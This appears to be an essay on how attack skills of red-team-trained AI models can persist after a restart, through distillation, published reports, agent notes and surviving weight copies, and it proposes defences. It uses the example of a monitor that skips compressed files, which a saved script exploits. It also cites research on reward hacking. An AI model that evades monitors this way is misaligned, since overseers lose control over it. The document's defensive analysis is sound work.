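The best-known recent case is Kratsios's unproven allegation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such training could explain K3's weakness at exploits, since Fable's answers would contain little about attacks. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models.

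K3 came closer to the leading models in a simulated attack on a company network, which depends more on patience and general competence than writing exploits does. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, or 60% of the leading models' 28.5, compared with 42% on exploits. This difference fits the conjecture, but it would also appear if K3 had little practice at writing exploits. Moonshot's account of K3.1 Pro supports this simpler explanation, because exploitation improved when later training included security tasks. GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, did worse than K3 on both tests, so K3's weakness isn't unusual enough to need a special cause.

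If the conjecture is right, distillation between different models mostly doesn't pass on what the teacher's answers leave out, which is mildly good news about restarts. But blocking harmful requests to the teacher doesn't necessarily make its other answers safe. Researchers from the MATS programme, Anthropic and Scale AI reported in January 2026 that fine-tuning a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs can close part of the gap in harmful capability between them.

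A developer can avoid this route inside the company by distilling only from copies that never had attack training. It then has to reteach the planning ability with harmless tasks, which adds to the cost of restarting. To hinder outsiders from distilling its model, it can refuse attack requests, watch for customers who collect answers in bulk and withhold the model's token probabilities. In Dubiński and colleagues' random-network experiment, a student trained on finished text alone learned nothing about the network, which suggests that withholding probabilities helps. These measures inconvenience honest customers, particularly security professionals, and a determined competitor can spread its requests over many accounts.

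### Published text about attacks

A company that finds a weakness in its monitor may publish a report on it. News articles and other researchers' papers follow, and a year later the next model's pretraining data includes all of this. Copies made from the current master copy are unaffected, but the next master copy may know about the attack before anyone trains it to attack.

In a related experiment in January 2025, Anthropic found that training a model on documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it changed how much the model cheated (*Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). The experiment measured the model's tendency to cheat, so it doesn't show that such documents would make a model better at cheating.

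How much a report adds to a model's skill probably depends on what is already public. One more account of a memory error would add little to the thousands that models already train on. But the company's report may be the only text on what its monitor fails to detect. Subliminal learning is a smaller concern here, because a new pretraining run starts from different random weights than the attacker did.

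The developer can fix the weakness before publishing, leave the working details out of the public version, and put a unique marker in the files so that whoever prepares training data can find and remove them. The marker takes almost no effort to add but works only if others look for it and nobody strips it out. Leaving out details has a more serious drawback, since other companies with similar monitors may need them to protect themselves. The developer can also filter its own next pretraining run. Filtering took less than 1% extra computation in O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiment, but a broad filter on security text would remove much of the material that defenders use.

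### Memories, notes and tools

An agent often keeps information outside its weights, such as notes for later sessions, saved scripts and a searchable database of past work. Suppose an attack-trained copy noted that a monitor skips compressed files, and saved a script that compresses its code to get past the monitor. If the developer replaces that copy but leaves the agent's working folder in place, the new copy can read the note and run the script immediately, without having learned the technique itself.

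Xu and colleagues cover this problem in their survey of unlearning, which they extended to agents in 2026. They list where unwanted information can persist after someone has cleaned the model: document collections, search indexes, long-term memories, caches, the state of tools, and records of earlier sessions. They treat a system as a set of such parts, linked wherever one copies from or influences another. Deleting the agent's note is not enough if a nightly job has already summarised it into a shared memory or a backup will restore it.

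Their standard for success is strict. Let V(p, a, h) be the influence that remains along a path p, when someone has access of type a, at a time h after the removal. The removal passes only if

V(p, a, h) ≤ ε_p for every p, a and h under consideration,

where ε_p is a limit that the developer sets beforehand. The system must also stay useful and otherwise much as it was. With five paths, three types of access and three dates, the developer needs 45 results, and a thorough test of the new copy's weights supplies only nine. A missing test leaves the claim unsupported. If some of the notes are on another company's servers, that company's assurance that it has deleted them doesn't count as verification.

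The survey is mainly about information such as personal records, and it concludes that testing a model alone can't show that information has been removed from everything around it. Nobody seems to have measured how much attack skill a new copy regains from an old one's notes. It would almost certainly regain some, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered hard biology questions well when given the relevant abstract.

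The simplest precaution is to run every attack-trained copy in an isolated environment with an empty memory, and delete the whole environment afterwards. The next copy then has to rediscover whatever the last one found, and so does the team that was using its notes. If the developer wants to keep some of the notes, a person has to read each one and every saved script, which takes longer the more the copy produced. This review is much harder once the notes have spread to memories that other agents share.

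### Surviving copies

A restart doesn't remove copies of the attack-trained weights stored elsewhere. Someone may have stolen a copy, an engineer may have left one on a test machine, or the developer may have kept one for research. A surviving copy can carry out attacks itself, and it can also produce the text and notes that pass the skill on to new models.

Released weights are the extreme case. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute warns that the growing cyber skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A later version can't correct this, because anyone can keep using the old one. The only effective precaution is to test the model before its release and withhold the weights if it is too good at attacks. A developer that withholds them gives up the customers and outside research that an open model attracts.

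For copies inside the company, the developer can encrypt the attacker's weights from the start and keep the key in one place. Destroying the key later makes every encrypted copy useless, including forgotten backups. This takes little effort, but it doesn't disable a copy that someone decrypted to run and then saved. The developer therefore has to limit who can run the attacker and log what they do, which slows down the people testing its defences.

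The advantage a stolen copy gives in general attack skill shrinks as other models improve. The institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. If that continues, a thief with an ordinary copy of a leading model would have only a few months' head start over people using open models, though special attack training could extend it. Information in the copy about one company's monitor doesn't become public in the same way, and it stays useful until the company changes the monitor. After a suspected theft, the company should replace the monitor as well as the model, and it may have to train a new attacker to test the new monitor.
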